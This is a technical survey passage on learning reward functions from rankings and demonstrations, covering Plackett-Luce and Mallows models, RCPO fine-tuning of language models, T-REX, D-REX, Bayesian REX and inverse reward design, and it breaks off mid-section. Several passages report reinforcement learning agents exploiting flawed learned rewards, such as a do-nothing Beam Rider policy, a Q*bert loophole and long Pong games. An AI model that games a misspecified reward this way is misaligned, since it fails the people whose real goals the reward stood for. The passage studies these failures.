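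Under Plackett-Luce, pairs that share no option are independent because they share no noise, so a learner can keep its comparisons independent by using each option only once. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this to get K/2 independent comparisons (rounded down) from a ranking of K options, and *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) does the same for a statistical test that requires independence. Nine options give 4 comparisons instead of 36. The learner has to choose the pairs before it sees the ranking, or it will have the same selection problem as with the best and worst options.

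Splitting full rankings into pairs works in the long run because each pair, taken alone, follows the Bradley-Terry model. Splitting partial rankings can fail. Suppose Alice names only the worst of the three flights. She names the cheap one with probability 0.603 and the nonstop with probability 0.038. If we split these answers into pairs, the nonstop beats the cheap flight 16 times as often as it loses to it, compared with 7.4 times in direct comparisons. Even with unlimited answers, the learner will estimate the difference in reward as 5.5 instead of 4. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) warns about this for partial orderings in general, and stresses that the learner must choose carefully which pairs to extract and how to weight them.

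The choice between the two methods made little visible difference in one recent experiment. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. A vision-language model ranked three, four or five images at a time by how close the arm was to finishing the task, and the researchers fitted a reward model either to the full rankings or to all their pairs. None of the nine comparisons between the methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest gap was for pressing the button with five-image rankings, where the success rate was 26 percent with the full likelihood and 7 percent with splitting. With only five runs per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

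### The Mallows model

The Mallows model takes a different approach. It starts from a central ranking μ₀ and makes other rankings less probable the further they are from it:

$$P(\mu) = \frac{q^{\,d(\mu_0,\, \mu)}}{\sum_{\mu'} q^{\,d(\mu_0,\, \mu')}}$$

The distance d is often the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The dispersion q lies between 0 and 1. When it is near 0, people almost always give the central ranking, and when it is near 1, all rankings are about equally likely.

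If Alice's true order is the central ranking and q = 0.5, she gives that ranking with probability 0.381. Swapping the top two flights and swapping the bottom two each have probability 0.190, since the Mallows model does not depend on how close the flights are in reward. Under Plackett-Luce, those probabilities were 0.145 and 0.278, because the bottom two flights are closer in reward than the top two.

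A learner that uses this model can therefore infer less about the weights. Every n between 2 and 6 puts the three flights in the same order, so each of these values gives Alice's ranking the same probability. The learner gets about as much from the ranking as it would by treating it as a set of inequalities, but it can tolerate some mistakes. It also doesn't have to assume that people make more mistakes when rewards are close, an assumption that could mislead it if their mistakes have some other cause.

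### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng tested both kinds of model on the fine-tuning of language models. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Instead, it calculates an answer's reward from the language model's own probabilities:

$$\hat r(y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

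Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model before training. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more probable. The constant λ controls how far π may move from π_ref. The full formula also has a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when we compare answers to the same prompt.

DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO) allows other choice models in its place:

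$$\max_\pi \sum_i \log P(\mu_i \mid S_i, \hat r)$$

S is the set of answers to a prompt, and μ can be a comparison of two answers, a choice of the single best answer, or a ranking of the top k. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of a top-k ranking is the product of the first k factors in the probability of the full ranking.

The researchers also used a Mallows model with a distance called the Reverse Major Index. This distance adds a penalty whenever someone ranks an answer directly above one that the central ranking places higher, and the penalty is larger near the top. The probability of a top choice then has a simple form. With q = 0.5, the person picks the best of three answers with probability 0.571, the second best with 0.286 and the worst with 0.143. With only two answers, they pick the better one with probability 0.667, whichever two they are. The person is therefore four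 times as likely to pick the best answer as the worst when all three are available, but only twice as likely when the middle one is missing, so the model violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Training minimises the following loss for each top-k ranking, where g is the logistic function:

$$-\log q(x) \left[\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} (|S| - i)\, g(\hat r(y_{i+1}) - \hat r(y_i)) + \sum_{y \notin \text{top } k} g(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y_k))\right]$$

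Each term is large when the model gives a lower-ranked answer the higher reward. The original Mallows formula uses a step function instead of g, but a step function is flat almost everywhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The smooth version depends on the size of the reward differences as well as the order of the answers. The researchers estimated q for each prompt from how concentrated the language model's predictions were, so prompts with more concentrated predictions get more weight.

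They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct on prompts from a dataset called UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000. Each model wrote five answers per prompt. A separate reward model scored and ranked them, so no people were involved in the ranking. GPT-4.1-mini then judged how often the fine-tuned models beat reference answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard (500 technical problems). These are the win rates for Llama, in percent:

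| Choice model | Training data | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (DPO) | Best and worst | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| Bradley-Terry (DPO) | All pairs from the top 2 | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Plackett-Luce | Best of 5 | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Plackett-Luce | Top 2 of 5 | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows | Best and worst | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
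| Mallows | Best of 5 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows | Top 2 of 5 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

The Mallows model with top-2 rankings beat DPO by almost 13 points on AlpacaEval. Switching the choice model from Bradley-Terry to Mallows on the same pairs added 8.5 points, and using top-2 rankings added another 4.3. Under Plackett-Luce, training on the best of five answers instead of the best and worst added 7.8 points, but including the second-best answer added nothing. Splitting the top-2 rankings into pairs gave the worst results in the table and took 11.5 hours of training, compared with 3.5 for the direct methods.

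Much of the gain disappears under other measures. After adjustment for length, the best Mallows result was less than a point above DPO, and SimPO, another pairwise method, beat both with 44.2 percent. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard instead, DPO scored 25.9 percent, while the Mallows model scored 25.8 percent with top-2 rankings and 27.4 percent with pairs, so the rankings gave no advantage.

Results for the other language models were also mixed. On AlpacaEval, Mistral's win rate was 37.6 percent with the Mallows method using top-2 rankings, compared with 19.9 percent with DPO. Gemma's was 59.8 percent, compared with 56.1 percent with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the Mallows method scored within about a point of DPO for both models, and its 16.9 percent for Mistral was below SimPO's 19.3 percent.

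Longer rankings didn't help either. On AlpacaEval, Llama scored 53.0 percent with the top two answers, 52.6 with the top three and 51.1 with the top four, which gives a complete ranking of five. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so these differences may be noise. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker answers is harder to judge and therefore less reliable. The benchmarks measure only how good the model's answers are, not whether it learned to compare mediocre answers correctly, which a learner needs to do when the best option is gone.

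### Partial orders and demonstrations

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) extended the idea of repeated choice to cases where a person ranks only some options against each other. Its algorithm, LEOPARD, represents each piece of feedback as a partial order, a set of statements that one trajectory is worse than another. A comparison is a partial order with one statement. Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent has done so far, and deliberately bad ones rank below it. If the person also ranked the demonstrations, the algorithm adds those statements.

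For each trajectory τ in a partial order, LEOPARD imagines a choice between τ and everything the order places below it:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau)) + \sum_{\tau' < \tau} \exp(\beta\, r(\tau'))}$$

The likelihood is the product of these terms over all trajectories and all partial orders. It equals the Plackett-Luce likelihood for a complete ranking but can differ for an incomplete one. If Alice says only that the cheap flight is the worst, LEOPARD multiplies 0.881 by 0.622 and gets 0.548, while the Plackett-Luce probability is 0.603. LEOPARD's calculation here is the same as splitting her answer into pairs, so it has the same bias.

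A total loss (negative log-likelihood) below log 2 guarantees that the reward function agrees with every statement the person made. This is because every term in the loss is positive, and a term is at least log 2 if the reward function gives some lower-ranked trajectory at least as much reward as τ.

Two simpler ways of combining demonstrations lack this guarantee. In the researchers' example, a person prefers behaviour C to B and B to A, and demonstrates B and C, while the agent starts out doing A. A learner could fit the data well by giving C a very high reward and B a lower reward than A. If the agent has to pass through B to discover C, it will stay with A, whereas a reward that correctly ranked B above A would lead it to move to B first.

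The experiments used four simulated tasks: making a two-legged robot run (Half Cheetah), crossing a grid beside a cliff, landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot walk (Ant). All the feedback was synthetic. The program generated noisy comparisons from the true reward, took demonstrations from agents trained on that reward, and ranked them correctly. LEOPARD received two or four good demonstrations and 64 to 512 comparisons, depending on the task. The baselines were an adversarial imitation method and the common practice of learning from demonstrations and then from comparisons. The table gives the average true reward at the end of training, over 16 runs, and uses the best-scoring version of either alternative.

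| Task | LEOPARD | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 |
| Cliff walking | 670 | 1 |
| Lunar lander | −140 | −684 |
| Ant | 2,630 | 150 |

These differences are large, but they don't show how much the rankings contributed. The alternatives couldn't use rankings of demonstrations, but they also differed from LEOPARD in how they combined the data and, in most versions, in how long they trained the reward model. The comparisons were also generated from the Bradley-Terry model that LEOPARD assumes, and human feedback would probably fit that model less well. For cliff walking, the researchers removed runs with extremely low rewards, including 2 of LEOPARD's 16 runs and 7 of the best-scoring alternative's 16.

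Mixing types of feedback helped on some tasks but not on others. Good demonstrations alone did best on the lander and Ant, while adding comparisons helped on Half Cheetah. Replacing half of the good demonstrations with bad ones reduced the final reward on Ant from 3,000 to 754 but gave the best result on the cliff, perhaps because the worst behaviour there earns such a low reward. The same framework could also use a designer's reward function by treating it as a ranking of the agent's trajectories, though Brown, Ek and Mullins haven't tested this. The ranking would keep the order of the designer's scores but not their size.

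## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Alice ranks flights from a list, but there is no list of options for driving a taxi or making a robot run, so researchers rank demonstrations, including bad ones. The learner looks for a reward function that accounts for the ranking, and can then search for a policy that earns more of that reward than any demonstration did.

### The widest gaps between ranks

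Castro and colleagues wrote RankIRL in 2011. It starts from demonstrators whom someone has sorted into k ranks, with rank k the best. For each demonstrator i it computes μᵢ, the average discounted features of their trajectories, so their expected reward under weights w is w · μᵢ. Between each rank r and the next one up, the algorithm places two boundaries. Everyone in rank r should score below a_r, and everyone in rank r + 1 should score above b_r. A quadratic programme then chooses the weights and boundaries together:

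$$\min \; \sum_{r=1}^{k-1} (a_r - b_r) + C \sum_{r}\sum_{i} \left(\varepsilon_i^{r} + \varsigma_i^{\,r+1}\right)$$

subject to

$$w \cdot \mu_i \le a_r + \varepsilon_i^{r} \;\; (i \text{ in rank } r), \qquad w \cdot \mu_i \ge b_r - \varsigma_i^{\,r+1} \;\; (i \text{ in rank } r+1), \qquad \lVert w \rVert \le 1$$

The boundaries must also satisfy a_r ≤ b_r ≤ a_{r+1}. Minimising the first sum makes the gaps as wide as possible, and the limit on the size of w stops the algorithm from widening them just by scaling up every weight.

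The slack variables ε and ς, which can't be negative, measure how far a demonstrator falls on the wrong side of a boundary, and C sets the penalty for this. The researchers used C = 1, at which moving a boundary past one demonstrator widens the gap by exactly as much as it increases the penalty. A demonstrator with a lot of slack may be in the wrong rank. When Castro and colleagues tried to learn good routes from taxi drivers, they struggled to rank the drivers well, and removing those with the most slack greatly improved the output.

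Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has to compute a new optimal policy every time it revises its weights, because it needs alternatives to compare with the expert. RankIRL can skip this step because the lower-ranked demonstrations already provide alternatives.

The main application was helping taxi drivers in Hangzhou find passengers. The researchers had a year of GPS records from 5,000 drivers. They used the weekdays of one month and chose ten taxis for each of three ranks, based on how much of the day each taxi was empty. Each direction of the 2,203 road segments was a separate feature, which made 4,406 weights. This was too many for their computers, so they divided the city into areas and solved each one separately.

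The resulting map gave high values to bus stations, hospitals and the airport, although the best drivers did not spend much time at the airport. Mountain roads and the city centre got low values. The low value for the city centre fits an earlier finding that the most successful drivers don't always go where demand is highest, because of the traffic. These results are plausible, but the researchers judged them only by inspecting the map, and did not test whether a driver who followed it would find passengers sooner. Thirty drivers can constrain at most 29 independent combinations of the weights in each area, and an area could have as many as 130 features, so much of the map may reflect the rule of choosing the widest gaps.

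### T-REX

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, replaced the chosen features with a neural network. Their algorithm, T-REX, needs only recordings of what happened and a ranking of them from worst to best. The network gives each state s a reward r̂(s), and the predicted return R̂(τ) of a trajectory τ is the sum of these rewards. Training minimises

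$$L = \sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log\left(1 + \exp\left[\hat R(\tau_i) - \hat R(\tau_j)\right]\right)$$

where τᵢ ≺ τⱼ means that τⱼ ranks higher. This is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, applied to every pair in the ranking.

Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network that has to interpret images. T-REX therefore cuts the demonstrations into short clips. For most video games, the researchers sampled 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long, and labelled the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one. Some of these labels must be wrong, because a lower-ranked demonstration can include stretches of good play. They also ensured that the clip from the better demonstration never started earlier in the game than the other clip. This improved the results, but it biases the network toward giving higher rewards to later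 stages of a game, whatever the player is doing.

In the second step, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the learned reward, without access to the true one. For the Atari games, the researchers removed the score and the number of lives from the reward network's input. They ranked demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs by their true scores. The table compares T-REX with the best demonstration and with the better of two imitation methods: behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions, and GAIL, which trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

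| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Better imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, although each score is the best of three training runs. A high score doesn't always mean that the learned reward was accurate. In Pong, the network learned to assign higher reward to long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, its predictions matched the true scores poorly, but the policy happened to find a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, for scoring points. The reward was more accurate in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, even when predicting the scores of play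 much better than the demonstrations.

The researchers also used T-REX to train simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible, using demonstrations at two or three levels of skill. The two-legged Half Cheetah travelled 47, 62 and 143 units after learning from three sets of demonstrations whose best distances were 13, 45 and 90. A Half Cheetah trained on the true reward reached 199. A hopping robot travelled between 10 and 16 units, compared with 4 to 8 for the best demonstrations. The four-legged Ant travelled 4.9 units after learning from demonstrations whose best distance was 1.6, but only 7 after learning from a set whose best distance was 55. In all these tests they added a standard penalty for using too much force, so they wrote part of the reward by hand.

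When neighbouring demonstrations in the hopping robot's ranking were swapped to test the effect of errors, T-REX performed well until about 15 percent of the pairs were in the wrong order. When paid online workers compared the Atari demonstrations, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, even though many of the workers' answers were wrong. For most of the robot tasks, ranking demonstrations by how late in training a program had produced them worked about as well as the true ranking. This suggests a learner could get a useful ranking just by watching someone practise.

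### Rankings made from noise

Later in 2019, Brown and colleagues removed the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. Their algorithm, D-REX, first uses behavioural cloning to imitate the demonstrator. It then runs the cloned policy at increasing noise levels ε, where ε is the probability that the policy takes a random action instead of its usual one. D-REX ranks each trajectory above every trajectory with more noise and gives the ranking to T-REX. For Atari, the researchers used five noise levels from 2 to 100 percent and 20 trajectories at each level.

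This requires the cloned policy to perform better than random behaviour and to get steadily worse as noise increases. If a clone picks the best action with probability p and there are many possible actions, the expected share of suboptimal actions is 1 − p(1 − ε). A clone that picks the best action 60 percent of the time without noise therefore chooses a suboptimal one 40 percent of the time, rising to 55 percent with ε = 0.25 and 70 percent with ε = 0.5. More suboptimal actions do not necessarily lower the total reward, but in the researchers' tests average performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

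D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. It scored 7,220 in Beam Rider, compared with 2,216 for the best demonstration, and 973 on Half Cheetah, compared with 188. It failed at Pong, scoring −9.5 where the best demonstration scored 14. Its huge score in Q*bert came from a known loophole in the game. To check whether D-REX was merely rewarding survival, the researchers trained a program to earn one point for every time step. That program did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

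These rankings contain no new information from the demonstrator, which limits what D-REX can learn about the options they passed over. Suppose it cloned Alice's purchase of the overnight nonstop and added noise. The noisy policy would buy the two rejected flights equally often at every noise level, so D-REX could infer that the nonstop was better than both but not how she compares the other two. Noise is more informative in a game, where random actions lead to crashes and lost lives that a competent player avoids. Even there, if noise makes two kinds of failure equally common, the ranking can't distinguish between them, however much more the demonstrator dislikes one.

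### A posterior without planning

T-REX and D-REX each produce a single reward function without estimating its uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method does estimate uncertainty, but it has to find the best policy for each candidate reward to calculate how probable a demonstration is under that reward. Finding one such policy can take more than ten hours in an Atari game, and the method needs thousands of candidates.

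Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided this planning by using rankings. Their algorithm, Bayesian REX, works as follows:

1. It trains a neural network on the demonstrations. As well as predicting which clip ranks higher, the network learns to predict things like the player's next action and the time between two frames.
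2. It freezes every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each state into 64 features φ(s), so the reward is linear again: r(s) = w · φ(s).
3. It adds up the features along each demonstration once and stores the totals.
4. It proposes a small random change to w, calculates the Bradley-Terry probability of the whole ranking, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the accepted weights a sample from the posterior.

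With 66 comparisons, the fourth step produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. A policy trained on the average reward from the posterior beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. It scored higher than T-REX in Breakout (391 to 221) but lower in Enduro (488 to 587).

The posterior treats all the pairs in a ranking as independent, which can make it too narrow if the person who made the ranking was unreliable. It also leaves out uncertainty about the frozen layers, so if they have discarded something the demonstrator cares about, no choice of w can recover it.

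The researchers also compared ranked and optimal demonstrations in 100 random grid-worlds small enough for the older method to handle. Each had 36 cells and four features. Bayesian REX received correctly ranked random trajectories, while the older method received the same number of optimal demonstrations from the same starting points. The table shows the average regret.

| Number of demonstrations | Ranked random trajectories | Optimal demonstrations |
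|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.779 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.421 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The paper concludes that more than five ranked trajectories are enough to match optimal demonstrations. The researchers tested no number between five and ten, so the number needed could be anywhere in that range. Two ranked trajectories do badly because they provide only one comparison, which leaves most combinations of the four weights possible. Two optimal demonstrations provide far more comparisons, since the older method uses a model of how the grid works and can compare what the expert did with every alternative. The number of comparisons in a ranking grows quickly, though, from 1 with two trajectories to 10 with five and 45 with ten.

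This is strong evidence that a learner can infer the best behaviour from ranked bad behaviour. But the ranking had no errors, and each learner acted in the grid it had learned from, where optimal demonstrations are most useful. The variety of the demonstrations also mattered. When Bayesian REX received 30 optimal demonstrations labelled only as better than random behaviour, its regret was 0.034, more than five times its regret with 30 ranked random trajectories.

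### Going beyond the best demonstration

A learner can do better than anything in the ranking because it learns about features, which can appear in new combinations or larger amounts. Alice ranked a 7-dollar overnight nonstop flight first, then an 8-dollar daytime flight with one stop, then a 6-dollar overnight flight with one stop. Her ranking implies that 2 < n < 1 + s, where n and s are the dollar amounts she would pay to avoid a night and a stop. An airline then offers a daytime nonstop for 8 dollars. None of the ranked flights had that combination, but the learner can be sure that Alice would prefer it to all three. Each ranked flight's price, plus what she would pay to avoid its night or stop or both, comes to more than 9 dollars, while the new flight's total is 8. If the learner knew only that she bought the first flight, it couldn't be sure, because n could then be zero and she would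 still prefer the 7-dollar flight.

The D-REX paper gives a condition that guarantees such an improvement. Let J be the expected true reward of a policy, π* the best policy and D the demonstrations. The learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrations' average if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert \epsilon \rVert_\infty}{1 - \gamma}$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, ε_Φ is the largest difference between the features that the learned policy and the best policy collect, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. With γ = 0.99, a largest error of 0.01 adds 2 to the required shortfall. A weak demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, which partly explains the large improvements in the Atari results. In practice, nobody can check the condition from a ranking, because the condition depends on errors in states that no demonstration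 reached.

The same paper estimates that each comparison between random trajectories halves the number of wrong rewards that remain, so seven comparisons would remove 99 percent of them. This is too optimistic because the derivation assumes that all wrong rewards are equally easy to rule out. A reward that is nearly right agrees with the true one on almost every comparison, so few comparisons rule it out. With two weights and comparisons in random directions, k comparisons leave on average 1/(k + 1) of the possible directions for w. Seven comparisons therefore leave an average of one eighth, and it takes 99 comparisons to remove an average of 99 percent.

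Extrapolation fails when something that correlates with good performance in the demonstrations doesn't elsewhere. Better players of Beam Rider survive longer, so a network can learn to reward survival. The Bayesian REX paper tested this with a policy that did nothing. The policy survived for almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator timed out, and scored zero. Its predicted return, averaged over the posterior, was 102.5, well above the 57.6 for a policy that scored 2,587 points. Training hard on such a reward may well produce a policy that does nothing but survive.

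The posterior did provide a warning in this case. The 5th percentile of predicted return, which a policy exceeds under 95 percent of the sampled rewards, was −1,557 for doing nothing and 31.5 for the good policy. But the warning isn't reliable. In Seaquest, doing nothing looked good even at the 5th percentile. In Breakout, a policy that scored 401 looked very risky, with a 5th percentile of −370, because the demonstrations had never scored more than 32.

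Adding more rankings corrected both problems. In Breakout, the researchers added one game played by the high-scoring policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one game of doing nothing, ranked below them. The high scorer's 5th percentile rose to 289, and the average prediction for doing nothing fell from 41 to −5. In Seaquest, one ranked example of doing nothing was enough. A learner can therefore extrapolate more safely if someone ranks the behaviour that its reward favours, including any that turns out to be bad.

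T-REX also failed at games with several objectives, such as Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to find a way through a maze while collecting things and avoiding enemies. The researchers suspect that poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game caused the failure at Hero. With demonstrations by novice human players, T-REX scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best human scored 2,600, but 20,000 in Video Pinball, where the best human scored 4,210.

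### Combining a ranking with an expert

An expert demonstration shows the learner what to aim for, while a ranking shows which kinds of failure are closer to success. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) combines them by treating learning as a game between two programs. One adjusts the policy to earn more reward, and the other adjusts the reward to fit a set of rankings. These rankings always place the expert above the current policy, so the reward has to change as the policy improves.

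The reward program doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair, it moves the rewards of states in the worse behaviour towards 0 and those in the better behaviour towards a fixed number k:

$$L_k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{worse}}\left[(r(s,a) - 0)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{better}}\left[(r(s,a) - k)^2\right]$$

If three behaviours share no states and every pair appears equally often in the data, the best fit gives them rewards of 0, k/2 and k. The middle one gets k/2 because it ranks above one behaviour and below the other. This even spacing makes the policy easier to train, but it is only a convention and would be the same whether the worst behaviour were a crash or a minor delay.

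The researchers proved that the final policy performs close to the expert's level, with the difference depending on how well each program works. The guarantee also limits how far the policy can outperform the expert. The method therefore gives up some of the extrapolation that T-REX is designed for in return for a reliable target.

They tested two ways of adding rankings. In the first, the program makes its own rankings by blending the policy's trajectories with the expert's and giving the blends intermediate rewards. With a single expert trajectory, and without seeing the expert's actions, this version reached 94 to 97 percent of the expert's performance with a simulated humanoid, compared with 78 percent for the best earlier method.

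The second way adds an outside ranking, and the researchers used it to make simulated robot hands open a door and turn a pen. Methods that had only expert demonstrations failed at both tasks, even with more expert data, but the researchers' method succeeded when they added ten ranked trajectories from another agent's training. T-REX did not get close to the expert's performance on these tasks, so the expert demonstrations seem to have mattered too. The door-opening result held even when 60 percent of the ranking data was noisy. This is encouraging for anyone with imperfect rankings, but it doesn't show how much the order of the trajectories helped, as opposed to having more examples.

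Sikchi and colleagues report that their method learns effective policies but not robust, reusable rewards. This is a serious limitation if the reward has to guide new choices when the expert's option is no longer available.

### Doing without a reward

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, object to estimating a reward at all. They argue that a policy trained hard on an estimated reward tends to improve one or two features and let the others become unacceptable. In their tests, T-REX learned to balance a pole on a cart almost perfectly but moved the cart from side to side much more than the demonstrators had.

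Their alternative comes from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, in which people look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. A demonstration shows what its demonstrator found acceptable, and the learner tries to do at least as well on every feature. If each feature f_k is a cost, such as distance from the landing pad, the method minimises the "subdominance" of its trajectory ξ relative to a demonstration ξ̃:

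$$\text{subdom}(\xi, \tilde\xi) = \sum_k \max\left(0,\; \alpha_k\,[f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)] + 1\right)$$

This is zero only if ξ beats the demonstration on every feature by a margin of at least 1/α_k. ξ is then better under any nonnegative weights that aren't all zero, so the demonstrator should accept it whatever their priorities. The learner doesn't need the weights or a ranking of the demonstrations.

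The researchers compared their method with two versions of T-REX, one unchanged and one given the same hand-chosen features as their method. The table shows the average true reward. The demonstrations came from human players in the last row and from a partly trained program in the others.

| Task | T-REX | T-REX with chosen features | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 199 | 199 | 198 |
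| Lunar lander | −171 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 1,335 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| Half Cheetah | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 20 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lunar lander, human players | −569 | −310 | 193 |

The results for the walker and human players support the objection, because in both cases T-REX was given a ranking and training on its inferred reward still led to poor behaviour. The hopper is a counterexample, since its learned reward led to a much better policy. Shah and colleagues also found that T-REX did exceptionally well on Half Cheetah when they varied the quality of the demonstrations.

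The reported results are more one-sided for acceptability, which measures how often a policy beats a demonstration on every feature. T-REX with chosen features scored zero on all five tasks with computer-generated demonstrations, and the unchanged version scored zero on all but pole balancing, where it scored close to zero. This comparison is less fair, because the subdominance method optimises something very close to acceptability and T-REX was not designed for it. A policy can also fail this test by being slightly worse on a feature that hardly matters to the demonstrator.

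Requiring an improvement on every feature also rules out worthwhile trade-offs. The 8-dollar daytime nonstop avoids a night flight but costs more than the 7-dollar overnight nonstop that Alice bought, so it doesn't dominate her purchase, even though she would be 2 dollars better off with it. The learner needs some information about her weights to recommend it, and her ranking of the two rejected flights was enough. If her usual flight sells out and each remaining one is worse in some respect, dominance can't determine which she should take.

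The objection therefore seems strongest against training hard on a single estimated reward, and weaker against using rankings to learn how someone compares the remaining options. Shah and colleagues themselves use preferences in one version of their method, which infers three cost features from demonstrations that someone has sorted into acceptable and unacceptable. That version scored 2,592 on the walker, the best result of any method, but −269 on the lunar lander, worse than either version of T-REX.

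## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

A person can also write down a reward function instead of demonstrating or ranking options. Suppose Alice writes one for a program that will buy her flights, as in the example from Mindermann and colleagues. She tests it on the three flights from before. Her first reward function is minus the price, and the program buys the 6-dollar flight. She wants the nonstop, so she adds a penalty of 5 for each stop. The program now buys the 7-dollar nonstop, and she considers the job done.

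| Flight | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 dollars, nonstop, overnight | −7 | −10 |
| 8 dollars, one stop, daytime | −13 | −13 |
| 6 dollars, one stop, overnight | −11 | −14 |

Alice forgot about overnight flights, which she would pay 3 dollars to avoid. Her proxy reward ranks the right flight first but puts the other two in the wrong order. She had no reason to notice, because she only checked which flight the program bought. But a program that takes the proxy literally uses it to rank all flights, including any that go on sale later. Given the earlier choice between a 10-dollar overnight nonstop and an 11-dollar daytime one, it wrongly buys the overnight flight.

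*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a learner treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she had in mind. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell imagined a household robot company that fills a warehouse with mock living rooms, where its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well. The final reward is good evidence about what they want in rooms like those, but it may be a poor guide to anything the warehouse didn't contain.

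### The reward design problem and its inverse

The computer scientist Satinder Singh and colleagues had already defined the reward design problem. It has four parts:

- a true reward r*;
- a training environment M̃, which is a Markov decision process without a reward function;
- a set of proxy rewards that the designer can choose from;
- a model of the agent, π(ξ | r̃, M̃), which gives the probability of each trajectory ξ when the agent pursues the proxy r̃.

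The designer looks for the proxy reward that leads to behaviour with the highest true reward. Singh and colleagues studied agents with limited abilities, which may do better with a proxy that differs from the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the designer is limited and makes mistakes.

In the inverse problem, the learner knows the proxy that the designer chose, the alternatives, the training environment and the agent model, and has to infer the true reward. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it causes in training scores well under the true reward. For linear rewards with proxy weights w̃ and true weights w*, the likelihood is

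$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right), \qquad \tilde\phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]$$

Here φ̃ is the average features of the agent's training trajectories, and β sets how reliably the designer picks good proxies. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, with the possible proxies as the choice set. The proxy's weights affect the formula only through the behaviour they cause.

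Suppose Alice could have written any of four proxies, and the program always buys the flight that scores highest:

| Penalty for a stop | Penalty for a red-eye | Flight the program buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 dollars |
| 0 | 3 | 8 dollars |
| 5 | 0 | 7 dollars |
| 5 | 3 | 7 dollars |

With β = 1, the model predicts that Alice will write each of the last two proxies with probability 0.484. She is as likely to leave out the red-eye penalty as to include it, since both versions lead to the flight she wants. If she didn't mind nights at all, each probability would be 0.495. So if the learner knows that s = 5 and thinks n = 3 and n = 0 are equally likely, seeing her proxy lowers the probability it gives n = 3 from 50 to 49.4 percent.

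The learner would reach the same belief if Alice had written the correct reward. Inverse reward design protects her from the consequences of forgetting a penalty, but it would also ignore one that she had thought about carefully.

### The normalising constant

To turn the likelihood into a probability, the learner has to divide by a sum over every proxy that the designer could have written. With a continuous range of proxies, the sum becomes an integral:

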